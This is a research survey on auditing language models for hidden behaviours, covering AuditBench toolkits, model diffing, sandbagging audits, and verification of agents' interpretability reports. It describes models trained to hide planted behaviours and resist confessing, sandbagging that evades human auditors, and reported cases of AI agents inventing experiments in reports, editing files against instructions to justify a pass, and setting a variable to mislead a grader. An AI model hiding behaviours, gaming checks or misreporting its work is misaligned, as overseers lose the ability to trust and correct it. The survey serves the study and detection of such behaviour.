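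An agent could test whether a target is pursuing an objective or only imitating what it reads by adapting the test that Højmark and colleagues ran on o3. The agent would invent a preference and change only whose preference it is. For example, one set of conversations could include a news article reporting that reward models give higher scores to answers that mention lighthouses. In a second set, the article would attribute the same preference to the readers of a travel magazine. Suppose the target mentions lighthouses in 1% of answers with no article, 5% with the article about readers and 40% with the article about reward models. The increase from 1% to 5% would measure how much the target repeats what it has just read, and the further increase to 40% would depend on the preference belonging to reward models.

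Even that result could be imitation, since the target might believe that chatbots generally follow their reward models. The agent could therefore test whether the target includes a lighthouse even when the user explicitly asks for none. If it does, it is putting what the reward model supposedly rewards ahead of the user's request. The agent should not mention reward models in its questions, because the target has learned to be guarded about them. The agent can also run this test without any record of the target's training, since it is fairly certain that nobody has trained the target to mention lighthouses.

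## Which tools help an auditing agent

The chocolate-omelette audits tested tools on only one model, so a tool that helped there might not help elsewhere. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with hidden behaviours and ran the same agent on all of them with 13 different toolkits. The agent did best when a helper model wrote large batches of prompts for it. Tools that use the audited model's internals helped on the easiest models but not on the hardest.

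### Fourteen behaviours, each trained four ways

All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, like flattery, appear in most replies, while others need a trigger, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or expressing scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up.

The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, both using fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model). In one, the model trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, it trained on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

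Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 9%. To reduce this, they collected confessions with an automated attacker and had a language model rewrite them without the admission. They then trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers and the other half with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions and prevented them more effectively.

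The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and 12 of the 13 toolkits add something else. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a judge model counts the run as a success if any guess is right. The agent completed 16 runs per target with each toolkit.

Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an agent that always listed ten common faults, such as flattery and deference to the user, would succeed on some of these models without learning anything about them. As in the earlier audits, every target also has something to find, so the test does not count false positives. Comparisons between toolkits are more reliable than the success rates themselves, because agents got ten guesses with every toolkit.

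### Thirteen toolkits

Three of the tools change how the agent can prompt the target. With prefilling, the agent writes the start of the target's reply. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. None of these tools helped when the agent had to write its own prompts, but they helped a lot when a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the responses.

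| Added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Results of a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Most of the gain came from the document-trained models. With text completion and a helper, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the models trained to imitate rewritten answers and 82.6% of runs on those trained with KTO. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well write similar text when it continues raw text, so the agent was probably recovering the training data, which earlier auditors had also searched for. The gains were modest on transcript-trained models and largely disappeared after KTO.

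The helper also gave the agent far more responses to read. The 25,000-token limit excludes tool output, so one short request could return 100 responses, while an agent with only chat had to write every prompt itself. The results therefore do not separate the benefit of varied prompts from the benefit of more prompts.

Five of the toolkits were white-box, meaning that they used the target's internals. Two steered the target, one towards honesty and one towards the state it was in when a prefill made it confess. The others gave the agent SAE features, logit-lens readings or answers from an activation oracle. Their average results depended on how the target had learned its behaviour:

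| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | White-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Within one point |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

Honesty steering lowers these averages. On the easiest models, in the top row, it scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%, well above the 40.2% for chat. If honesty steering lowered scores on the KTO models by about as much as it did overall (13 points), the other four were only about a point worse than chat there, which would make them useless on the harder models but not harmful.

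Two design choices affect the comparison in opposite directions. The researchers tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all trained by imitation, which may have inflated the white-box tools' results on the models where they helped. But the SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools accepted no instructions and each returned a fixed report on 50 generic prompts, so the agent could not use them to inspect the target when it did something odd.

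On transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none did more than 2.1 points better. Some targets may have been hard to audit because they seldom showed their behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B, and found that only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. The Llama models all showed their behaviours more than the original Llama, but by varying amounts.

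### Why good evidence fails to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by asking a judge that knew the hidden behaviour whether the tool's outputs contained strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well on this test made little difference to the agent. The researchers call this discrepancy the tool-to-agent gap and attribute it to three causes.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent had text completion but no helper, it never used the tool. When it used prefilling, it often started the reply with words the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose. The helper succeeded partly because it used the tool well on the agent's behalf.

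**Noisy tool output misleads the agent.** The researchers built an honesty vector by running the target model on an honest and a dishonest response and subtracting one activation from the other. They then steered the model by adding this vector at every token. Models steered this way often confessed to misalignment they did not have. The agent noticed that the steered and unsteered answers differed and spent its time investigating the false confession.

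The researchers chose the steering strength by counting how many responses gave evidence of the true behaviour, so the tuning did not penalise false admissions. An agent could check an admission by applying the same kind of steering to the original Llama model. If that model also admits to resisting shutdown, the target's admission is very weak evidence.

Petri's results also distracted the agents. Petri ran its default scenarios, many of them about sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

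**The agent does not always turn a clue into the right hypothesis.** In one document-trained model that opposed AI regulation, the SAE tool returned features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems. The agent asked about AI policy, compared the answers with the model's views on other kinds of regulation, and found the bias. It succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with this tool and 1 of 16 with chat alone. With activation oracles it succeeded in 14 of 16. Prefilling and text completion with a helper each led to success in 15 of 16, so the agent could find the bias without access to the model's internals.

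Another behaviour is hard-coding the expected answers to an impossible programming problem and presenting the result as a complete solution. The SAE tool found a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the right subject, but the agent responded with generic coding questions and puzzles. It needed to set an impossible problem with visible tests to expose the behaviour, and nothing in the feature's label suggests that.

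Tests overstate how useful a clue is to an investigator when the judge already knows about the hard-coding, because such a judge will see the connection at once. The regulation clue was easier to use because its label named the topic to ask about. A hidden goal is more like the hard-coding case, since its label might name a subject without indicating the goal.

Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best current models, and a stronger agent would probably lose less of the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect helpers to matter less as agents improve.

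The benchmark also contained a fault that nobody had planted. A language model searched 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for unintended behaviours, without being told which ones to look for, and found that some targets continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. A follow-up check found this in about a fifth of the transcripts, nearly all from KTO models. The researchers found the cause in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the KTO examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments.

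### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the activations in the middle layer:

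$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_n)\right)$$

Here $x_n$ is a passage and $j$ is the token position. Patchscope and the logit lens turn $\bar\delta_j$ into a list of words. Steering, which adds a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ while the model writes, makes the text more like the fine-tuning data. For one model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the list included "Culinary", although the passages had nothing to do with baking. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began to write about cake.

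An agent running on GPT-5 received the word lists and 20 pairs of steered and unsteered replies, and could then send five prompts to both versions of the model. The comparison agent had no access to activation differences but could send 50 prompts. The agents investigated 33 fine-tuned models, and another model graded their reports from 1 to 5.

| | Activation differences, 5 prompts | Chat only, 50 prompts |
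|---|---|---|
| Broadly right (grade 2 or above) | 91% | 39% |
| Right about specifics (grade 4 or above) | 30% | 1% |

Even with no prompts, the first agent was broadly right about 82% of the models. These are much larger gains than any white-box tool achieved on AuditBench. But for most of the models, a grade of 2 required identifying only the general subject of the fine-tuning, such as baking, which is easier than identifying a behaviour and much easier than identifying a goal.

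### Traces that ordinary training may not leave

Minder and colleagues present their result partly as a warning to other researchers. If every fine-tuning example is about cake, a model can reduce its error by representing cake on every input. To test this explanation, they replaced the part of the activation that lay along $\bar\delta_j$ with its value from the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested. It also improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them, as we would expect if the trace is a form of overfitting.

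More varied training leaves much weaker traces. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the target subject weakened them substantially, and when the two kinds were equally common, no agent averaged above 2. Fine-tuning a model for general chat left little or no detectable trace. This method might therefore fail to detect a goal that emerged during the varied training of a commercial model.

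Even among deliberately altered models, small differences in training affect how much a tool reveals. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gave an auditing agent models with planted clinical biases. One of the tools translates activations into words. For gender bias, it revealed less in models that had kept more of their original chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). For racial bias, it revealed more in models with higher accuracy in their own domain (0.49). One altered model is therefore a poor basis for judging a tool. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that how readable such models are depends strongly on how researchers train them.

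Comparing the models' predictions can recover some of what the activation differences miss. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the scores, or logits, that the two versions give to each possible next token $v$ after a text $x$:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

They do this at 30 positions in each of about 1,000 ordinary texts, record the 100 largest increases at each position, and count how often each token appears among them. This can find changes far too small to notice in conversation. Suppose fine-tuning makes "chocolate" ten times more likely as the next word, from one in a million to one in 100,000. The model would still hardly ever write it, but its score would rise by about 2.3 ($\ln 10$) relative to the other tokens, and that increase could easily be among the 100 largest.

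With the same GPT-5 agent, this method beat activation differences at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. It needs the full list of next-token scores from both versions of the model, which commercial services rarely provide, but it does not need access to either version's internals.

Kocher and colleagues also tried it on the open replication of the chocolate-omelette model. Tokens for "AI" took the top four places and "chocolate" came eighth. Other tokens matched at least a third of the 52 biases, but the researchers had the list of biases when they made these matches, which made the task much easier. They link "Tech" to urging users to keep up with technological progress, which an auditor without the list could hardly guess from the word. And "AI" may appear only because the training documents discussed AI. An agent would still need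 behavioural tests to find out what the model does with these subjects.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* brings before-and-after comparison to AuditBench. Its white-box method takes the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix and keeps only the largest component,

$$W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} \approx \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value and $u_1$ and $v_1$ are its directions. This isolates the implanted behaviour if fine-tuning changed the weights mainly along one direction. The method did much better than earlier ones on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on transcript-trained ones. A black-box method that amplifies differences in next-token scores matched it, and could use a model with a safety prompt for comparison when the original was unavailable.

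### Comparing finished replies

Auditors outside a company often have only the text that two models write. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave each pair of models 1,000 real user prompts and compared two ways of finding differences in the replies. In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, a program groups similar ones, and the language model summarises each group. In the other, the researchers run both sets of replies through a separate model with an SAE and look for features that fire more often on one set.

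The simple method and the SAE method predicted differences in new replies about equally well, but the simple method gave more useful descriptions. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, it described the change as unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, while the SAE method described connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions. Only the simple method detected that the fine-tuned model's replies were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

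This result does not test white-box tools, because the SAE belonged to the model that read the replies and neither method had access to the target's internals. Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that its user was female. Kempf and colleagues looked into why and found that the model never stated this assumption in its replies, and that few of the prompts gave it any reason to. They suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption.

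### When prompting is enough

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had already studied models with a secret belief about the user's gender. Prompting worked best on them. An auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time when it could start the target's reply with words such as "My secret is:", or have the target write the user's side of the conversation. The logit lens and SAEs also helped, but less. A model doesn't need to represent its secret while refusing to answer, so the secret may be missing from the activations that the auditor reads.

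But their auditor already knew that the target had a belief about the user's gender, and only had to choose between male and female. In Kempf and colleagues' comparison of replies, nothing indicated that gender mattered. The two results together suggest that prompting works well once an auditor knows what to ask, and that the best argument for white-box tools is that they might help the auditor work that out.

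Cywiński and colleagues also corrected their own white-box results. In an earlier draft, white-box tools were unrealistically effective on models hiding a secret word, because the training data was so narrow that the models represented the word all the time. The researchers then added ten unrelated examples for every example that taught the secret, and the white-box tools' advantage shrank.

Karvonen and colleagues tested white-box tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the output of a function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A predictor agent read the original conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE.

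None of the three tools improved the predictions. Changing the predictor's language model didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight. The outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change. But when the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's text included a statement that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

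Karvonen and colleagues think the difference from earlier audits lies in where the cause is. A planted secret tends to appear in the activations as something absent from the conversation, so an agent can look for whatever seems out of place. In the Gemma example, the cause was already in the prompt. They also question whether the tools suggest new hypotheses. In each of the four published cases they examined, a natural language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a behaviour, but Claude Opus could guess that cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

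The study did not let the predictor steer the target or patch its activations, because such an experiment would come too close to revealing the answer. Its result therefore applies only to reading internals, not to experimenting on them. An investigator who can edit the prompt and rerun the model doesn't need to do either for behaviours like Gemma's. White-box tools are better suited to finding a hidden goal, because its cause may not be in the prompt. In the audits of the omelette model, an autoencoder helped when the agents had no training data to search.

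### When prompting fails

A model can also hide something while its replies look normal. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked a team of people to find which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team knew what it was looking for, but the developers of the underperforming models had trained them to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine.

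The team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and checking activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three innocent models, largely because of odd habits that the builders had added as distractions. Probes, simple classifiers that read activations, correctly indicated deception in one of the underperforming models across many tests. But they also raised false alarms on innocent models, and habits such as overusing double negatives could trigger them.

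Further training was the most effective method. A single correct worked answer was enough to restore an underperforming model's full ability. Some models that weren't underperforming also improved, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly in this second phase. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing underperformance, even where it can't reliably detect the problem. The equivalent for a hidden goal is less clear, because an auditor can't write a correct answer without knowing what the goal has changed.

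## Checking an agent's conclusion

When nobody knows a model's goal in advance, researchers can judge an agent's conclusion only by checking the work behind it. Two cases from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 show how to turn a hint from a model's activations into a supported claim. Researchers did the checking in both, though an agent with the same tools could have run most of the steps.

### Two hints from Claude Opus 4.6

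Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation the model replied in Russian, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read its activations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The explanations described the user as someone whose first language was Russian. Two findings count against the possibility that the model was only reacting to the word "vodka" in the prompt. The explanations mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

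They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to a foreign language, a different one each time. In each conversation, the explanations referred to the right language long before the reply began, and hardly ever to any other foreign language. So the NLA was not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

None of this explained why the model would settle on a language so early and on so little evidence. The researchers suspected faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Training on such examples would teach a model to guess a user's "real" language from faint traces in the English. They later found training data that matched this description. This was the decisive evidence, because the data exists independently of the NLA and the researchers had described the fault before they found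 it. A stronger test would be to remove the faulty examples, retrain the model and see whether the foreign-language replies stop.

The other case began when automated behavioural tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's result. The researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggest that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer.

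To test this, they built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on its own earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. An attribution graph does not depend on a language model's description of the activations, so its agreement with the hypothesis is good evidence about where the number came from. Suppressing the feature and checking whether the model switches to 492 would test the cause more directly.

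There is less support for the researchers' further conclusion that the model had noticed the discrepancy and was not planning to deceive anyone. They based this on the explanations mentioning deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The graph has no bearing on this conclusion, and the lack of earlier mentions is weak evidence because the same NLA missed suspicion at tokens right next to the ones where Opus 4.6 expressed it.

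In a similar case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the follow-up experiment used a different model. Mythos Preview had used a macro in a script against its instructions, and had also set a variable to indicate that it had used none. The NLA's explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. To study this kind of awareness, the researchers steered Opus 4.6 in the toy task where it had to pick an odd number. Their result is stronger evidence for the method than for the claim about Mythos Preview.

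### Experiments that exist only in the report

An agent's account of its own experiments also needs checking. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) argues that agents can already run interpretability experiments and that the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting what they produce. Tan, Xiaoyan Bai and Ari Holtzman compared agents' reports with the code behind them.

Some reports described ablations (experiments that switch off part of a model) when the code contained none. Others described a check as causal when it was not. One agent had to validate a circuit and wrote code that never ran the model. The code only checked whether each component was in the agent's starting list, so any circuit drawn from that list would have passed.

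Bai and colleagues found less blatant problems among their 30 projects. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was higher, at 0.72, which suggests carelessness more than cherry-picking. Another agent claimed to have found the circuit that handles unanswerable questions, but removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. None of the 20 agent projects passed the check for error bars or significance tests on the main results.

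Human researchers' projects passed 79% of the checks, compared with 75% to 76% for the agents' projects. Four of the ten human projects failed the check on statistical significance. One published project lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper, so missing code is a reason to rerun an experiment but doesn't prove that nobody ran it.

Reading the code can also show that a criticism of an agent is mistaken. A human judge criticised one agent for switching to a larger model without justification, but its code would switch only if the original model failed to load.

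The agent that Bai and colleagues built to review the projects found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had found, and 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks when it could run the code, and on about 45% when it could not. However, the three experts were authors of the paper, and each project had only one expert reviewer.

In early runs, the reviewing agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and it tended to give passes when the criteria were ambiguous. The researchers restricted its access to files and tracked every change. They also hid the original report from the agent that reran the experiments, so it could not copy the conclusions.

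### Auditors that repeat an accusation

Having a second agent read and approve a report is a much weaker check than having it rerun the experiments. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) studied this outside interpretability, using a simulated supply chain. Six agents each handle one step and file a report, and an auditor then names the step where a fault entered.

In 7,996 runs where there was no fault and no agent raised an alarm, the auditor never identified a step as faulty. In runs where there was no fault but an agent raised an alarm, the auditor wrongly identified a step as faulty 34% of the time when one model wrote the reports and 63% when another did.

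Each alarm included a short statement of where the agent thought the fault had entered. With one of the two models, no agent named the right step in about 60% of the runs that Arslan analysed. In those runs, the auditor found the right step only 4% of the time from the reports, but 60% of the time from the raw documents. Deleting the short statement, and nothing else, raised the 4% to 45%. When an agent had named the right step, the same deletion lowered the auditor's accuracy from 71% to 56%. If $w$ is the share of runs in which no agent names the right step, the deletion helps overall when

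$$41.2\,w > 14.7\,(1-w)$$

which means when $w$ is above about 26%.

These figures will not carry over exactly to audits of language models. But most single runs of Anthropic's investigator agent failed, so an outer-loop agent that combines the runs' reports might do better if it read only the evidence in them, not the conclusions.

A reviewer must also decide which follow-up experiments are worth running, and current models are not good at similar judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

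The TASTE labels are opinions about experiments that nobody had run, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from its evidence. *rTaste* (2026) tests something closer to an agent's own work. Its agents read a new paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments, predicted the outcomes and chose among their proposals. They were worse at judging their proposals than at making them.

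### What each check rules out

Writing a prediction before the experiment prevents an agent from fitting its explanation to the result. Khan and colleagues required their circuit agent to do this. Researchers can do the same for a whole study by registering a hypothesis in advance. Arslan registered the prediction that agents would report fewer problems when they shared responsibility for reporting them, especially in longer chains, but the data did not support it. Arslan's findings about false alarms came from later, exploratory analyses, and because of the registration, readers know to treat them with more caution.

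Testing a method on clean models, which have nothing to find, shows whether it would produce the same evidence anyway. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B and to a version of it with the hidden objective of exploiting reward-model errors. The ordinary Llama falsely confessed on four of the questions, agreeing, for example, that it had a hidden objective and that it did whatever it believed reward models rate highly. An agent that asked only those four questions would have attributed the hidden objective to a model that didn't have it.

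*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) used a clean model to check a new way of getting confessions. The method trains a second model, the student, to imitate a suspect model's ordinary replies, in the hope that the student learns the secret faster than it learns to hide it. With the most direct prompt, students of 14 AuditBench models confessed 65% of the time on average at their peak, compared with 22% for the original models.

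When the process was repeated with a teacher that had no planted behaviour, the student confessed to each of 12 of the 14 behaviours at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, the rate reached 16.5%, because the student often invented a goal when pressed to name one, such as keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. It did this fairly often before training too, so most of the effect came from the prompt. A confession about user engagement is therefore weaker evidence of a planted behaviour than a confession about Russian interests.

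Clean models are just as useful for checking behavioural tests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their replies. It also trained a matching control for each. It tried ten attacks on every model, such as writing the start of the model's reply. The attacks brought out the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the misbehaving models and the controls.

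A second method rules out errors that are peculiar to one tool, provided that the two methods don't share the same weakness. An activation oracle and an NLA, for example, could both report what a language model would guess from the prompt. The same researchers propose a quite different check for a behaviour that an agent already suspects. They fine-tune the target on blatant examples of the behaviour but update only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters. They then compare the result with full fine-tuning:

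$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

Here $e_p$ is a judge's score for how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a fraction $p$ of the parameters, and $e_1$ is the score after training all of them. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need less training to show it everywhere, so its $R$ should be higher than a control's.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, sometimes produces false claims that it has run code. With $p$ at 5%, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour. $R$ was 0.00 for two behaviours that a large prompt search had not found in the model, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. An auditor can use the method without knowing which prompt triggers a behaviour. But the researchers have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit, and it detects behaviours but not the goals behind them.

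Suppressing a feature can also serve as a second method. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted objectives such as promoting a brand of mousse cake. Suppressing selected features completely removed the objective from the target's answers. However, the researchers selected those features by comparing answers to prompts that brought out the objective with answers to matched controls, a comparison that an auditor who didn't know the objective could not have set up.

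Comparing an agent's report with its execution log rules out invented and empty experiments. It can also recover findings that the report left out, as in the audits of the saboteurs and the omelette model. But the log can't show whether the agent would have written the same report regardless of what its tools returned. Haklay and colleagues tested for this by scrambling the tools' results.

### How often an accusation would be right

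Published audits have rarely included clean models:

| Audit | Models with something to find | Clean models | Clean models accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omelette model, by people and by agents | 1 | 0 | Not measured |
| AuditBench | 56 | 0 | Not measured |
| Saboteurs at Anthropic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Deliberate underperformance, before further training | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In the last two audits, people made the final judgements. None of the four provides a false-alarm rate for an agent working alone. The samples are also very small, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge about their own game. An auditor that accused 78% of clean models would still clear two out of two about 5% of the time. An auditor would have to clear 29 clean models in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-alarm rate is below 10%.

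The false-alarm rate matters a great deal if hidden goals are uncommon. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden goal, that an agent finds it 42% of the time, and that the agent also accuses 10% of clean models. The 42% is the success rate that VentureBeat reports for Anthropic's pooled agents on the omelette model. The other two rates are assumptions. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Accused | Not accused |
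|---|---|---|
| 100 models with a hidden goal | 42 | 58 |
| 900 clean models | 90 | 810 |

The share of accusations that are right is then

$$\frac{42}{42+90} \approx 32\%$$

A clean report would not be very reassuring either. It would lower the probability of a hidden goal only from 10% to 6.7%, because 58 of the 868 models that the agent doesn't flag have one.

The share of correct reports would be 82% if the agent reported a goal in only 1% of clean models, and 13% if it did so in 30% of them. The 32% figure also depends on the agent reporting nothing when it fails to find a real goal. If it named a wrong goal for half of the 58 models where it fails, the share would fall to 26%.

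An independent follow-up would help a lot. Suppose it confirms 80% of the right accusations and 10% of the wrong ones. About 34 right accusations and 9 wrong ones would remain, so 79% of the remaining accusations would be right. But if the follow-up were an auditor that confirmed 63% of the wrong accusations, the rate in the worse of Arslan's two results, about 57 wrong accusations would remain alongside the same 34 right ones, and only 37% would be right.

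### Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

In all the audits in the table, researchers had planted the behaviour or goal. Some game-playing agents have learned a wrong goal by accident, which is closer to what auditors of ordinary models worry about. In the video game CoinRun, the player has to collect a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when researchers moved the coin to the middle, the trained agent typically ignored it and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same problem in mazes. An agent trained with cheese in the upper right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

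No published test appears to have required an interpretability agent to find such a goal without knowing about it. In the closest work on the maze, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), researchers who already knew what was wrong studied a network that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They identified parts of the network that track where the cheese is, and could predict from a few features of a maze whether the network would ignore the cheese. An agent that found only those parts might well report that the network's goal is to reach the cheese, which is true only in some mazes.

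*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared how different training methods affect what agents attend to and represent by applying interpretability methods to five agents trained on CoinRun.

CoinRun also shows why a control is needed before attributing a goal to an agent. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right still got the coin in 59% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The researchers thought the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the 59% isn't good evidence that its goal was to get the coin.

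A blind test on CoinRun agents would take fairly few resources, and clean controls would be easy to make. *Goal Misgeneralization* found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to go to the coin wherever it was. Researchers could train several dozen agents this way and several dozen with the coin always at the far right, mix them up, and ask an interpretability agent what each one is pursuing. This would measure both missed goals and false alarms, on goals that nobody deliberately planted. Because these networks process images rather than text, the interpretability agent would need image tools like MAIA's, and the results would not show how well it can use verbalizers or search training documents.
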